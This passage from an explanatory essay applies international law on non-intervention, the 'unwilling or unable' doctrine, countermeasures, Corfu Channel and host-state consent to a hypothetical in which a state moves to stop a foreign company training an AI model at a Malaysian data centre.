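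One such rule is the ban on intervention. Under the *Nicaragua* judgment, a state may not coerce another on matters that the other is free to decide for itself. Malaysia is free to decide which companies may rent computers there, so an operation meant to force it to expel its Chinese tenants would probably break the rule. An operation that only damaged a tenant's files might not, because it wouldn't be meant to change Malaysian policy. Spying on the site would be a crime under Malaysian law, but international law has no general ban on espionage in peacetime.

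### A host that knows nothing

The United States has sometimes justified attacks on another country's territory by saying that the country's government was "unwilling or unable" to deal with a threat there. It made this argument in 2014, when it bombed the armed group Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Australia, Turkey and several other governments have made similar arguments. Others, including Mexico and Brazil, have questioned whether the doctrine is law, and the International Court of Justice has never adopted it.

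Even governments that accept the doctrine apply it to armed groups that carry out attacks or are about to. It wouldn't cover a Chinese company that trains a model in Johor, because the company has attacked nobody. Malaysia also wouldn't count as unwilling or unable to stop the training. A government that has never heard of the training isn't unwilling to stop it, and Malaysia is plainly able to, because it can order an operator to switch off its machines. The monitoring state would first have to tell the host government what it knew and give it time to act, unless it had strong reason to think that a warning would reach the tenant.

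A state whose rights have been violated may take countermeasures, which means temporarily breaking an obligation it owes the offender, for instance by suspending part of a trade agreement, to make the offender stop. Under the conditions the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, countermeasures must be proportionate, may not include force and must be reversible as far as possible. The injured state must normally ask the offender to stop first. Countermeasures excuse a breach only towards the state that did wrong. If China had broken a promise to the United States, this would not entitle the United States to violate Malaysia's rights by damaging a data centre in Johor.

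Malaysia itself would have to have done something wrong, and it is hard to say what. No treaty limits AI training. States do have a general duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights. The International Court of Justice described this duty in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The court held Albania liable because Albania must have known about the mines. It also said that a government's control over its territory doesn't prove that the government knows about everything that happens there. But the injured state may rely more on indirect evidence, since it can't go in and look.

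Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to collect evidence. The court ruled unanimously that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, even though the navy found the mines and Albania was at fault.

If a monitoring state gave Malaysia solid evidence of the training, Malaysia could no longer claim ignorance, and it would be knowingly allowing the training if it continued. But *Corfu Channel* applies only if the activity violates another state's rights, and training a model doesn't do so unless an agreement forbids it. If the three governments had signed such an agreement, Malaysia could be in breach, and Washington could consider countermeasures but still couldn't use force.

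Malaysia's consent would remove most of these difficulties. If a government allows foreign officials to operate on its territory, their actions are lawful towards that government as long as they stay within what it has agreed to. Malaysian police could seize the servers, or American specialists could help them copy the tenant's files before the operator cut the power. The consent would have to come from someone with authority to give it, so a friendly officer in the security services would not be enough. It would also have to be freely given, so Washington could not rely on permission obtained by threatening to bomb the site.
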